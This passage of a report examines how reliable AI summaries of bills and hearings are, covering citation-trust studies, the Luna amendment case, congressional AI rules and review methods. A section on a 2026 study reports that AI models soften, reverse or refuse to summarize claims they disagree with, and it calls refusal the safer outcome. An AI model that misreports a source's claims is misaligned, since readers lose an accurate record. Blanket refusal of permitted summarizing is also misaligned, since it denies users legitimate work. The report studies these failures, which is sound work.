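None of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. ParliamentRAG used GPT-4o, a much older model than the Gemini 3 behind NotebookLM, which may explain its weaker prose. But the researchers used ParliamentRAG's search to choose the relevant passages for NotebookLM, so the test can't establish which system would do better from the full record.

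Tritella and colleagues didn't measure whether the sentences around the quotations were accurate. Even if they were, the deputy quoted might not speak for the whole group. The system chooses one leading representative for each group, based partly on committee membership and past legislative work. This ensures that the summary includes small groups, but it could easily leave out a deputy who disagrees with the rest of the group.

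The equivalent for a congressional hearing would be a section for each witness and each member who spoke, with exact quotations. One section per party would be too coarse, because witnesses don't belong to the parties, and members of the same party may ask them for different things.

### When a model corrects the witness

Developers train models to avoid spreading false or harmful claims, which can lead a model to change what a witness said when it summarizes a hearing. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking for a one-sentence summary of each document in 940 pairs. The documents in each pair were worded identically except for a central claim, which the model would accept in one and reject in the other. For example, one might report that the Earth orbits the Sun and the other that the Sun orbits the Earth.

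Every model summarized documents it disagreed with less faithfully than those it agreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 percentage points, for a small model without specific safety training, to 32.3 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude faithfully summarized 99.0 percent of the documents it agreed with and 66.7 percent of the others. Larger models in the same family generally had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 points at 70 billion, so using a more capable model won't necessarily fix the problem.

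When summarizing health misinformation, false science and social stereotypes, a version of the open model Tulu 3 reported the opposite of the document's claim 46.9 percent of the time, with no sign of the change. Claude Sonnet did this in only 1.3 percent of cases but refused to write a summary in 46.6 percent. A refusal is inconvenient but much safer in a legislature, because the reader knows that something is missing.

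Suppose a witness, Dr. Hahn, tells a committee that COVID-19 vaccines permanently alter human DNA, which is one of the false claims in the test. A second witness, Dr. Okafor, replies that the body breaks down the vaccines' mRNA within days. A model could summarize Hahn's testimony in several ways:

| Summary | What the reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| "Hahn said that the vaccines permanently alter human DNA." | What Hahn actually said |
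| "Hahn raised questions about the vaccines' effects on DNA." | Hahn took a milder and more defensible position |
| "Hahn falsely claimed that the vaccines alter human DNA." | Someone at the hearing may have established that the claim was false |
| "Hahn said that the vaccines do not alter human DNA." | The two witnesses agreed |

If the summary reverses Hahn's claim, Okafor's reply no longer answers anything, and the summary no longer shows that the two disagreed. A member deciding whether to challenge Hahn, or to invite Hahn again, would also miss the best reason for doubt, which is that Hahn made a false statement at the hearing.

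Anyone who opened the cited passage would catch the reversal. The softened version is more likely to pass a citation check, because a person who read Hahn's words would probably agree that they raised questions about the vaccines' effects on DNA. Softening is also the more likely error. Zahraei and colleagues tested seven models on 328 real posts containing health misinformation and found only two reversals in 4,592 summaries. But when simply asked for a summary, the models were unfaithful to between 37 and 46 percent of the posts, mostly because they weakened the claims.

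That range probably overstates the problem for hearings. The researchers counted phrases such as "according to the document" as weakening because the document had presented its claim as established. In a hearing summary, though, a careful writer would add "according to Hahn." A verb such as "alleged" is more questionable, especially if the summary uses it for one side's witnesses and "explained" for the other's.

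Most testimony is also less clear-cut than a claim about DNA. On contested political, historical and scientific questions, where training had not given the models a confident answer, every model was faithful at least 86.6 percent of the time when asked directly for a summary. A model is therefore more likely to report both sides of an argument about scheduling laws than to report a medical falsehood as the witness stated it. The risk is greater when a witness gives new information that contradicts the model's training, such as a revised figure, because the model may change a true statement to match its training.

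Asking the models to reason before writing didn't reliably help, and it made Claude Sonnet much worse. Its share of faithful summaries of documents it disagreed with fell to 10.3 percent, partly because it often treated them as satire or thought experiments. That was understandable to a degree, because the test documents presented absurd claims as the findings of large studies. There is less reason to read a transcript with a named witness that way.

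Telling models to report only what the document stated, without adding knowledge or judgment, helped most of them. The typical gain was 8.8 percentage points, but five of the fifteen models got worse. Without the instruction, one of those five, Gemma 3 12B, often reported a false claim accurately and then added a separate note that it was wrong. The researchers count this as faithful, but the instruction prohibited the added note.

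For testimony, a better instruction would allow the note but keep it separate from the summary. The summary would attribute to Hahn the claim that the vaccines permanently alter human DNA, citing Hahn's testimony. If it mentioned that Okafor disagreed, it would cite Okafor. Any correction from outside the hearing would go in a note marked as the tool's own and cite the outside source, since the hearing record could not support it.

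## What happens when legislators rely on a wrong summary

Most errors in bill summaries probably go no further than the first reader. They do harm when someone repeats them in a briefing, a hearing or a speech. Public accounts describe heavy use of chatbots in Congress, and in one case an incomplete summary pasted from a chatbot stayed with an amendment until the House adopted it. None of these accounts identifies a vote that a wrong AI summary changed, so any example of how that could happen has to be invented.

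### One claim from memo to press release

Suppose an aide has a tool summarize the committee's version of the scheduling bill, which lowers the threshold in section 12(a) of the existing law from 50 employees to 35. The summary includes this claim, with citations to section 2 of the bill and section 12(a) of the law:

> Every employer with 35 or more employees would have to give 14 days' notice of schedules.

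The summary's only error is the word "every", because section 12(d) of the law exempts seasonal employers. The aide works for Representative Moss, whose district has dozens of summer camps.

| Step | What happens | Who could catch the error | Cost if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff memo | The aide copies the claim | The aide, by reading all of section 12 | The office works from a wrong account of the bill |
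| Briefing | The aide tells Moss that the bill covers summer camps | A committee lawyer or a camp owner, if Moss asks one | Moss decides to oppose the bill unless it exempts camps |
| Hearing | Moss asks Omar Diaz, the economist, how many camps would close | Diaz or the bill's sponsor | A false premise enters the hearing record |
| Amendment | Moss proposes to exempt camps, with a summary that describes them as newly covered | The lawyer who drafts the amendment | Members debate a problem that doesn't exist |
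| Vote | The amendment fails, and Moss votes against the bill | The sponsor, during debate | Moss opposes a bill that Moss would have supported |
| Public statement | Moss announces a vote "to protect our camps" | A reporter or a camp owner | Camps prepare for a duty they don't have |

The aide has the best chance of catching the error, because the aide has the citations. But opening both links wouldn't be enough, because the cited passages support the threshold and the 14 days, and the exemption is three subsections further down. Moss hears the claim in conversation, without citations, and has no particular reason to doubt it.

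Diaz may know a great deal about staff turnover but nothing about section 12(d). If Diaz answers at the hearing, "Some of them would struggle," the transcript will appear to show an expert agreeing that the bill covers camps. A model that later summarizes the hearing could write "Diaz said that some summer camps would struggle under the bill" and cite the right page, giving the original error a citation that supports it.

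The amendment could do lasting harm if it passed. The law would exempt seasonal employers in one subsection and summer camps in another. Courts generally try to give every provision some effect, so a judge might conclude that the older exemption had never covered camps, because otherwise the new one would be pointless. A ski school that is run like a camp but not called one could then lose an exemption it has today.

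The aide could fix the memo in a minute before the vote, but correcting the error afterward would require Moss to admit publicly to having misread the bill. Moss would therefore have a good reason to say nothing.

### Whether readers open the citations

The two citations would probably make the aide's memo more convincing. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested how citations affected the trust of 303 people recruited online. Each participant typed ten questions into a website and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one or five. Some of those who saw citations got links that a web search had found for the answer, and others got links from other people's questions.

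Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even if the links were random, although they trusted answers with valid links more than answers with random ones. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Few participants checked the citations. The researchers counted moving the mouse over a citation, which displayed the link's address, as checking it, whether or not the person read the source. Even so, participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8 percent. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 114 never checked one.

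Participants who checked an answer's links tended to trust the answer less. Trust averaged 7.55 for answers whose random links had been checked and 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Glancing at a link's address may therefore have been enough to cancel the trust a random link added. But people who already doubted an answer also had more reason to check it, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

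A glance at the link would be much less useful for a bill summary. A random link is often obviously wrong, such as a recipe site under an answer about taxes. A misgrounded claim in a bill summary usually links to the right bill, so the address would reassure the reader. The aide would have to read the cited passage and, for the error about seasonal employers, the text around it.

An aide whose job depends on the memo may well check citations more often than people who earned two dollars for the whole session. But if six people in succession each had an independent 10 percent chance of opening a citation, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one of them did. The chance is lower in Moss's case because the citations disappear after the memo.

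False citations can also raise trust. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment on a large, nationally representative US sample. Participants trusted AI search less than ordinary search on average, but links and citations significantly increased their trust in it, even when incorrect or invented.

In the study by Ding and colleagues, participants also trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. The researchers suspect that participants phrased these questions to match what they already believed. A member who asks a chatbot "How would this bill hurt summer camps?" also invites an answer that matches what they already believe, and may trust it just as much.

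Readers who open the source still have to notice where the summary differs from it, and even trained annotators often misjudge whether a source supports a statement. An aide with several bills to read in one morning is unlikely to do better than an annotator with one document and written instructions. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how readers judge research abstracts, also warns that readers could mistake overstated results for faithful ones.

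No published experiment appears to have measured how many errors legislators or their staff find in bill summaries. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could plant one wrong exemption or date in five of ten summaries, then give aides all ten with the bills attached and a realistic time limit. Comparing summaries with and without citations would show whether citations help aides find errors or merely make them more confident.

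Asking a second chatbot is a weak check. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Forum AI asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36 percent of their answers about elections contained a factual error. That rate doesn't apply to a model given the bill's text. But a second model can still repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same incomplete text, as happened when two AI tools reported the House hearing that Congress had postponed.

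### How members and staff use chatbots

Chatbots already help with several of the steps in Moss's story. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers. One Republican aide uses Microsoft Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. The aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions, so a false premise could reach a witness even if no one had summarized a bill.

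Members use chatbots too. Representative Mike Flood asked one where private equity firms were buying homes while he was working on a housing bill. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. He told The Washington Post that users can't know whether it is completely correct, but that it puts them "on the right path". That is a sensible way to treat a first answer, as long as someone checks the details later.

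The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in 2025, and about half are in use. Both chambers have rules for chatbots, but most of the staffers interviewed didn't know them. The interviews don't show how common any particular use is, because the reporters didn't survey a random sample of offices.

Staffers also told the newspaper that the tools occasionally invent bills. The article gives no count and no example of an invented bill that got past an aide. These accounts are evidence that staff catch at least some errors, though invented bills are the easiest to catch. An aide who has learned to look for fake bill numbers may still trust a summary that omits an exemption in a real bill.

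### The Luna amendment

The best-documented case concerns an amendment to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. In June 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida sent a summary of the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may debate. The first line contained a time stamp, 11:25 a.m., and the words "Claude responded" because an aide had copied part of a chat with Anthropic's model into the public record.

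The aide seems to have also copied the end of the request, because the text before the time stamp included "Identical to H.R. 100 (118th Congress)". This may have been a sample of the format the aide wanted, but in the committee's list it looked like a claim that Luna's amendment copied a bill from an earlier Congress.

Washington Post reporter John Hudson caught the mistake and posted a screenshot on June 24, and the line later disappeared, according to The Advocate (2026). Luna replied that staff had used AI to check the spelling and grammar of the summary, "not the actual amendment text itself", according to The New Republic's *MAGA Congresswoman Caught Using AI to Write National Security Bill*. She also wrote that staff had instructions to double-check their work, and that nobody ever drafts legislation with AI. The aide who writes spending amendments with Copilot is a counterexample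 to that last claim.

Removing the stray line did not make the summary accurate. The Verge's *Congresswoman denies staff used AI to write defense funding amendment* quotes the beginning of Claude's reply. As far as the quotation goes, it matches the summary that the House Rules Committee printed in July word for word. That summary leaves out important limits in the House Rules Committee's copy of the amendment:

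| Subject | Printed summary | Text of the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Military activities covered | All Defense Department activities, support and operations at the southwest land border | Only those in support of civil authorities |
| Help for civilian law enforcement agencies | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Use of military force | Not mentioned | The section does not authorize it |

The exclusion, which is on the last page among the definitions, could be large because troops at the border have often assisted Customs and Border Protection, a law enforcement agency. A member who read only the summary would reasonably conclude that the Secretary of Defense had to bring all the department's border work under one named operation with its own budget line. The amendment's heading could leave the same impression, because it also describes border activities without stating the limits.

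It isn't clear whether the office or Claude left out the limits, because the aide's full request is not public. The office may have written the summary and had Claude correct only the grammar, or Claude may have written it from the amendment. The amendment's file name appears to contain its upload time, 11:26 a.m. on June 23. If the chat took place that morning, the aide submitted the text about a minute after Claude replied, which left the office little time to compare the summary with the amendment.

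House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide for the party's members, then repeated the incomplete summary without adding the missing limits. The chairman of the Armed Services Committee offered the amendment on the floor in a package with 79 others. The rules allowed up to 40 minutes of debate on the package, or half a minute per amendment. The House adopted the package by voice vote, and House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced the passage of the whole bill in July.

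The committee's list linked to the amendment's text, so anyone could have checked the summary against it. The committee also labeled the summaries as "derived from information provided by sponsors". Readers who saw that notice knew the account came from the sponsor, but not that a chatbot had generated it.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1641* (2026) records that Luna's office or the committee reportedly corrected the summary. The correction fixed the pasted line but didn't add the missing limits. The case is good evidence that a conspicuous mistake can draw attention away from a more important one. But nobody has identified a member who misunderstood the amendment or would have opposed it with a better summary, and a voice vote doesn't record how each member voted, so the case isn't evidence that the House made a wrong decision.

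### Faulty drafts at the House drafting office

Lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel turn members' ideas into bills and amendments. One of them would be well placed to stop Moss's unnecessary exemption, because anyone who drafts an addition to section 12 has to read section 12. In August 2026, Politico reported that AI was adding to the office's work, based on interviews with eight current and former officials. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarizes that report.

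The complaint is about bills that congressional staff and outside groups draft with Claude or ChatGPT and then send to the office. One person who has advised the office on AI said that fixing such a draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch. The errors resemble those in summaries:

- Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, said that AI struggles to tell whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant.
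- Another person described a definition of "state" that includes only the 50 states, which could shut Washington, DC, and tribal nations out of a federal program.
- Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the office, warned about incorrect references to existing law.

A wrong definition is more dangerous in a bill than in a summary, because the bill's text becomes law if it passes. But these accounts are about drafting, so they don't show how often AI summaries are wrong. Politico also found no bill written entirely by AI that had reached a vote in either chamber.

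The figures are weaker evidence of a flood of requests than the headline suggests. The 72 percent rise in requests to the office that Politico cited compares only the first 60 days of this Congress with the same period of the last one. Over 13 months, the office received 23,239 requests, up 5.7 percent from 21,979 in the previous Congress. If the two sets of figures are comparable, requests after the first 60 days fell by about 6 percent.

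AI could still be making each request take longer to handle. Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March that text from outside often takes significantly longer to review and revise, whether a person or a computer wrote it. He expected AI to increase the workload. The office had 78 attorneys in the first year of this Congress, which works out to about 300 requests per attorney over the 13 months, and 58 percent of the attorneys have less than ten years' service. Attorneys who have to repair a chatbot's definitions have less time to question Moss's aide about an exemption that camps already have.

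### Documented harm and plausible harm

The documented harm so far is modest. Luna's office put stray text and an incomplete summary into a public record, and drafting lawyers have reportedly lost time to bad drafts. A wrong AI summary could plausibly also lead to a mistaken vote, a misquoted witness or a distorted legislative history, but the public accounts include no confirmed example of any of these, in Congress or in a legislature abroad.

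Misquoting a witness would probably be the easiest harm to document, because the witness has a strong reason to complain and can point to the transcript. If Moss said Diaz had testified that advance notice raises turnover, Diaz could object the same day. Proving that a wrong summary changed a vote is much harder, because members vote for many reasons. Moss might have opposed the scheduling bill anyway.

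A distorted legislative history could take years to matter. When a law is ambiguous, judges sometimes consult hearings, committee documents and floor statements to work out what the legislature meant. A lawyer could quote Moss's question as evidence that members thought the bill covered summer camps. The law's exemption should defeat that argument, but the argument might succeed if the provision were less explicit.

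The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because the errors that become public are the ones that are easy to see. Hudson noticed a time stamp, and if the aide had copied the reply without it, the same omission would probably have passed without comment. Using AI still carries a stigma among congressional staff, according to an aide whose remarks to Politico appear in The Next Web. An office that discovered such an error might therefore keep quiet about its source.

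Governments elsewhere have had similar trouble with invented references. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would partly refund the Australian government for a report that cited nonexistent academic papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In the United States, critics accused federal judges that month of using AI to write orders with serious factual errors, according to The New Republic. These cases show that AI errors can get past review in institutions that take documents seriously. The comparison with bill summaries is imperfect because an invented paper is easier to expose than an omission like the one in Luna's summary.

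### The summaries that members already use

Human summaries are often poor too, which is the best argument for letting legislators use AI. The sponsors of amendments to the defense bill supply the information in the official summaries, and they have an incentive to make their proposals attractive. In House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026), one summary says that audits will support American farmers and "not foreign competitors". Another argues against the section its amendment would strike, saying that the section would integrate Israel into the Pentagon's "most sensitive" research.

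Others are careless or nearly useless:

- In 2025, the House Rules Committee printed a summary that read, in full, "Modifies federal statutes 50 USC 797 and 18 USC 1382."
- In 2026, the House Rules Committee's summary of an amendment on recycling began by overriding state laws that differ from federal standards, then limited this to state rules that are not "different".
- The House Republican Cloakroom printed a summary with an aide's note about uploading a new file still attached, much like Luna's stray line.
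- The two lists disagreed about what the House would cut to pay for a pair of research projects. The committee's list took the money from Navy aircraft, and the Cloakroom's took it from a Marine Corps fire support system.

None of these is known to involve AI, although an aide could have used it for any of them. The last discrepancy may come from a difference between versions, since the sponsor had revised both amendments.

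Members can't make up for bad summaries by reading everything. The committee's amendment numbers for the 2026 bill reached at least 1,342, and spending two minutes on each amendment would take about 45 hours. Official summaries often arrive late, if at all. In June 2026, after the Armed Services Committee had finished its work on the bill, Congress Docket's *H.R. 8800 National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still listed no CRS summary. For many bills, the realistic alternatives to an AI summary are the sponsor's account, a lobbyist's fact sheet or nothing.

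AI summaries should therefore be compared with what members would otherwise read. The French test of amendment summaries is one of the few to make such a comparison, and experienced drafters rated the best models' summaries only slightly below their colleagues'. But those colleagues were civil servants who summarized amendments as part of their job. Amendments to the defense bill would make a more realistic test, because each comes with its text and a summary from its sponsor. Researchers could have a model summarize a few hundred of them and count the serious errors in its summaries and in the sponsors'.

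Even if AI and human summaries had equal error rates, AI errors might be harder to notice. A member who reads a sponsor's summary knows what the sponsor wants and can discount the praise. Errors in an AI summary don't lean in a predictable direction, and its citations tend to raise trust. Rival offices also write their own summaries. If the sponsor's office says the scheduling bill exempts camps and an opponent's office says it doesn't, someone will look it up. If both offices use Copilot, they could get the same wrong answer and never notice a problem. One advantage of an AI summary over a partisan one is that nobody wrote it to win a vote, at least if the user asked a neutral question.

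The case for AI is strongest in state legislatures with few staff. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation, according to The Washington Post. Lawmakers there have no full-time staff, so a tool that explains 50 bills in an evening could help Hulse more than a member of Congress with a dozen aides. But legislators in Hulse's position also have the fewest people to check a summary against the bill and catch its mistakes.

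## How legislatures check summaries before use

Congress regulates which chatbots its staff may use and what they may type into them, but it mostly leaves individual offices to check the answers. A reviewer can find contradictions, wrong citations, overstatements and material omissions only by reading the bill, and often the law it amends, but few current checks require this.

### House and Senate rules

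Neither chamber publishes its AI policy, but POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, has reviewed both. The House policy, dated September 2024, generally allows staff to use AI for internal work that involves no sensitive information or major decisions, according to The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. A manager must approve more sophisticated uses, such as drafting talking points for a member. Staff may not make deepfakes or enter constituents' personal information. They also may not use AI to make personnel decisions or finalize legislation, according to The Washington Post, which obtained internal policies from both chambers.

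An office memo summarizing a public bill seems to fall into the least supervised category. In the invented example, Representative Moss's aide could write "Every employer with 35 or more employees would have to give 14 days' notice of schedules" in a memo without asking anyone. If the aide then had a chatbot turn the memo into talking points, a manager would have to approve them. But the citations would probably be gone by then, and the manager could easily overlook the missing exemption for seasonal employers.

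The ban on finalizing legislation doesn't cover summaries either. The Washington Post reports that Representative Luna's office broke no House rule by submitting text from Claude, even though the summary left out important limits in the amendment.

The Senate's rules depend on how sensitive the data is. Since October 2025, it has had one tier for non-sensitive data and another for official Senate data, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. By that standard, a public bill poses almost no risk, even if a chatbot summarizes it badly. 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reprints the notice that cleared those three products for Senate data in 2026. The notice lists "summarizing information" and preparing briefing material among Copilot's routine uses. It refers staff to the Senate's unpublished AI policy but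 contains no instruction to check what Copilot writes.

In theory, a staffer who breaks the rules can lose access to the tools, lose their job or even go to prison. Nobody who spoke to The Washington Post knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Enforcement largely depends on staffers reporting their colleagues or themselves, which is hard when most of those interviewed didn't know the rules. One former senior House staffer called his office's use of chatbots "a free-for-all". Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation reports in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* that people at every training session feel unsure of what they may do.

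One reason for the confusion is that members run their offices independently. In an interview in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews, 2026), Wilson explained that the chambers' technology departments approve products but avoid telling offices how to use them. The approved products also differ between chambers. As of June 2026, Claude was available to House staff but not Senate staff. Better training and stricter enforcement would protect constituents' data but do little for accuracy unless the rules also required someone to compare summaries with bills.

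### Office policies and guidance for parliaments

Some members have banned AI from their offices. A ban prevents AI errors but often leaves staff with the sponsor's own summary, which can be just as incomplete. According to The Washington Post, Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan lets her staff use AI to "enhance and streamline" their work but not to generate final products such as floor speeches. Her office requires staff to take training and holds unannounced spot checks.

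Spot checks help with accuracy only if the person doing them opens the bill. Even then, they are a reasonable way to find out that a tool is unreliable but do little to protect a particular vote. If an office fully checks one summary in ten, chosen at random, any particular wrong summary has a 90 percent chance of getting through. By the time a tool has produced ten wrong summaries, the office has a 65 percent chance of having caught at least one.

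The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organization of 183 national parliaments, has published more general guidance. Its *Ethical principles* distinguishes a "human in the loop", who mediates every decision a system makes, from a "human on the loop", who monitors the system once it is running. A human in the loop would have to review each bill summary before anyone used it. A service that summarizes every bill in a session may only be able to monitor the system, so some readers will see an error before the monitor does.

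The guidance also advises parliaments to set measurable criteria for acceptable behavior and to give a specific person or body the authority to withdraw a system that doesn't meet them. It lets each parliament choose its own criteria. For example, a parliament might require that no more than 2 percent of bill summaries omit an exception that changes who the bill covers. Without a criterion this specific, a tool could pass because its summaries are well written.

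IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* recommends first trying out summaries in a safe "lab" and having experts validate the output. This is good advice, but "validate" could mean anything from skimming a summary to reading the amended law. An expert who already knows the bill might notice a contradiction while skimming, but skimming is unlikely to reveal a wrong citation or a missing exemption.

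AI systems in use abroad don't yet provide a review procedure that other legislatures could copy. Estonia began a pilot project in late 2023 to develop two AI search assistants for legislation, according to Wilson (2025), and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has worked with AI since 2013, according to IPU's *About the guidelines*. Neither parliament appears to have published instructions for reviewing an AI summary of a bill, and the French government doesn't appear to have published any for its summaries of amendments.

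### Verifying one claim

Suppose a reviewer receives the aide's claim about employers with 35 or more employees, with citations to section 2 of the committee's bill and section 12(a) of the existing law. The reviewer would need to take four steps:

1. **Open the cited passages.** Section 2 changes "50" to "35", and section 12(a) requires 14 days' notice. A citation to the section on fines would fail here, and so would a claim that turned "may" into "must".
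2. **Confirm the version.** The introduced bill has 25 where the committee's version has 35. The reviewer should also make sure that the copy of section 12 is current, because another law may have changed it.
3. **Read the amended law.** The reviewer puts "35" into section 12(a) and reads the whole sentence as it would then stand. This confirms that the number refers to employees and that the sentence imposes a duty.
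4. **Look for exceptions.** The reviewer reads the rest of section 12 and the definitions, then searches for other provisions that mention section 12(a). Section 12(d) exempts seasonal employers, so "every employer" is wrong.

The claim passes the first three steps, so an aide who stopped there would still tell Moss that the bill covers summer camps.

Software can shorten some of this work by matching quotations to the source or fetching the amended law, but someone still has to interpret the results. Charlotte Lee worked on the House Clerk's comparative print suite, a project for showing how bills would change existing law. In First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By*, she says the suite prompted users to verify changes that the software couldn't work out. A summarizing tool could similarly flag every claim for which it had not retrieved the amended law.

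### How long a full check takes

No published study appears to have timed reviewers of AI bill summaries, so any estimate depends on assumptions. The estimate below assumes a summary with 15 claims about a ten-page bill that amends six sections of existing law, and a reviewer who knows how to read legislation and has the relevant laws at hand.

| Step | How often | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
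| Confirm the version | Once | 3 | 3 |
| Compare a claim with its cited passages | 15 claims | 2 | 30 |
| Read the amended law and make the edit | 6 sections | 5 | 30 |
| Look for exceptions and definitions | 6 sections | 5 | 30 |
| Read the whole bill for omissions | Once | 15 | 15 |

The total is 108 minutes. A bill that amended no other law would take about 48 minutes, while one in which each claim depended on a different section would take more than three hours.

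Most of this is reading that the reviewer would also have to do to write the summary by hand. The only extra step is comparing the claims with their passages, which takes 30 minutes. Suppose that writing the summary would take an hour after 78 minutes of reading, or 138 minutes in total, and that each faulty claim takes five minutes to correct. Checking and correcting the AI summary would then take 123 minutes if it had three faulty claims, saving 15 minutes, and 138 minutes if it had six, saving no time.

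AI-drafted bills reportedly already take the House's drafting lawyers longer to fix than to write from scratch. But drafting is harder to speed up than summarizing. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices before writing any statutory language. A chatbot's draft is written without that conversation, so the lawyer may have to work out what the office wanted as well as correct the text. Someone reviewing a summary can compare it with the bill or hearing record.

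An office without 108 minutes has to decide what to skip. In 48 minutes, it could read the whole bill and compare all 15 claims with their cited passages, but ignore the amended law. In the same time, it could read the whole bill and check only the five claims that matter most to the member, fully and against the two sections of law they depend on, which would catch the error about seasonal employers. The second choice is usually better before a vote, as long as nobody treats the other ten claims as verified.

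### CRS's plan and an office's own tool

CRS has responded to its failed trial by looking for smaller jobs for AI. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that the agency is breaking the bill-summary workflow into "discrete steps". One of the first is identifying which bills are headed to the floor, so that analysts can summarize those first. Mistakes at this step are easy to catch by checking the floor schedule, and they can't introduce false statements into a summary because an analyst still writes every sentence.

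However, this step saves little of the time that summaries take. According to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026), Donfried said that CRS mostly needs help with summaries of bills that don't reach the floor. A better list of floor bills would still leave those bills until last. The step also may not require much new technology. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) reports that a communications director in Representative Laura Friedman's office built a bot to track House floor action as a side project in early 2026.

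CRS made a more ambitious request, for $1.6 million a year for staff and a confidential model. The model would be valuable for members' private research requests, but summarizing pending bills doesn't require one because the bills are public. Summarizing them also doesn't require the $5.4 million AI platform that the Library of Congress requested separately. First Branch Forecast reviewed the House's fiscal 2027 funding bill in summer 2026 and found that it mostly left out such investments.

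Critics think the Congressional Research Service (CRS) is too cautious. The American Governance Institute (2026) urged the House to press the agency to become more agile and build tools around the needs of members and staff. In March 2026, the acting Librarian of Congress told appropriators that CRS could not risk a single hallucination or bad citation. Wilson replies that no AI system can meet that standard, so an expensive platform would go unused, and that commercial models will outpace any custom model Congress orders. Wilson proposes giving CRS $100,000 to compare at least two existing products in tests led by the analysts who do the work.

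Wilson is probably right about custom models, especially since the French test found that a general model with good examples did slightly better than a smaller one trained for the task. But CRS has good reason to keep a strict standard for what it publishes, because members of both parties rely on its summaries without checking them. Applying that standard to drafts would be a mistake. A draft with two errors is useful if an analyst can find and fix them faster than writing a new one. CRS could measure this by timing its analysts on both tasks, which would be more informative than another pass rate.

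By contrast, Representative Keith Self's office uses a tool that summarizes bills for less than a dollar each, outlines parliamentary considerations, and drafts a regulatory impact statement, according to the Committee on House Administration. The staff who built it know what their member wants and can rerun it whenever the bill changes. Another advantage is that the damage from a mistake may stay within one office, whereas an error in a CRS summary could mislead hundreds of offices at once.

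The low price applies only to generating the analysis. If staff time costs $60 an hour, the 108-minute check costs $108, so a cheaper model would hardly change the total. Checking one summary for each of the roughly 15,500 bills in this Congress would take about 28,000 hours, or roughly 15 people working full time for a year. The approach is practical for Self's office because it needs to check only the bills its member cares about. The tool's regulatory impact statements need a different kind of check, because they predict what a bill would do to businesses and agencies, and no passage in the bill can confirm a prediction.

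Neither Self's office nor the committee, whose chairman praised the tool, appears to have published a test of its accuracy. In July 2026, a House subcommittee launched a program that gives staff a secure "sandbox" for building similar tools, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmaker Seeks Budget to Build AI Assistant for House Staffers*. The House could require every bill summarizer built there to summarize the same 50 recent bills and have experts check the results. Offices could then choose a tool by its rate of serious errors.

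### Disclosure labels

Readers who see a summary labeled as AI-generated know to be careful, but not which parts to check. The House attached a more detailed disclosure to its own AI guardrails in 2024. Alder's *Congressional panel outlines five guardrails for AI use in House* quotes the footnote, according to which humans wrote the early drafts, AI helped with clarity partway through, and "subsequent reviews and approvals were human." This is an honest account of the process, but on a bill summary the same words could describe a manager who approved the text without opening the bill.

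The words "Claude responded" in Luna's summary were an accidental disclosure label, and they didn't lead anyone to add the missing limits. A label is more useful if it records what a person actually checked:

> This AI summary covers the version of the bill reported June 3. On June 4, a staff member checked claims 1 to 5 against the bill and section 12 of the scheduling law. Nobody has checked claims 6 to 15.

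Labels can also invite corrections. The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 generates a new AI summary for each version of a bill and puts a "Report AI Issue" link on every summary. Readers who know the bill can spot contradictions and are likely to report them. Omissions will probably be reported less often, because readers are unlikely to notice a missing exemption unless they already know it exists.

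Disclosing AI use can be politically damaging, which gives offices a reason to avoid it. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, faced a backlash in October 2026 after citing Google's Gemini to support a position on who may attend cabinet meetings, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026). Labels would work better if every office had to use them, because honest offices would then not look worse than the others.

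### The California proposal

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on December 7, 2026, to prevent AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Any law made that way would be invalid, but Krell didn't explain to NPR how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decision-making. The amendment would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers and then voter approval.

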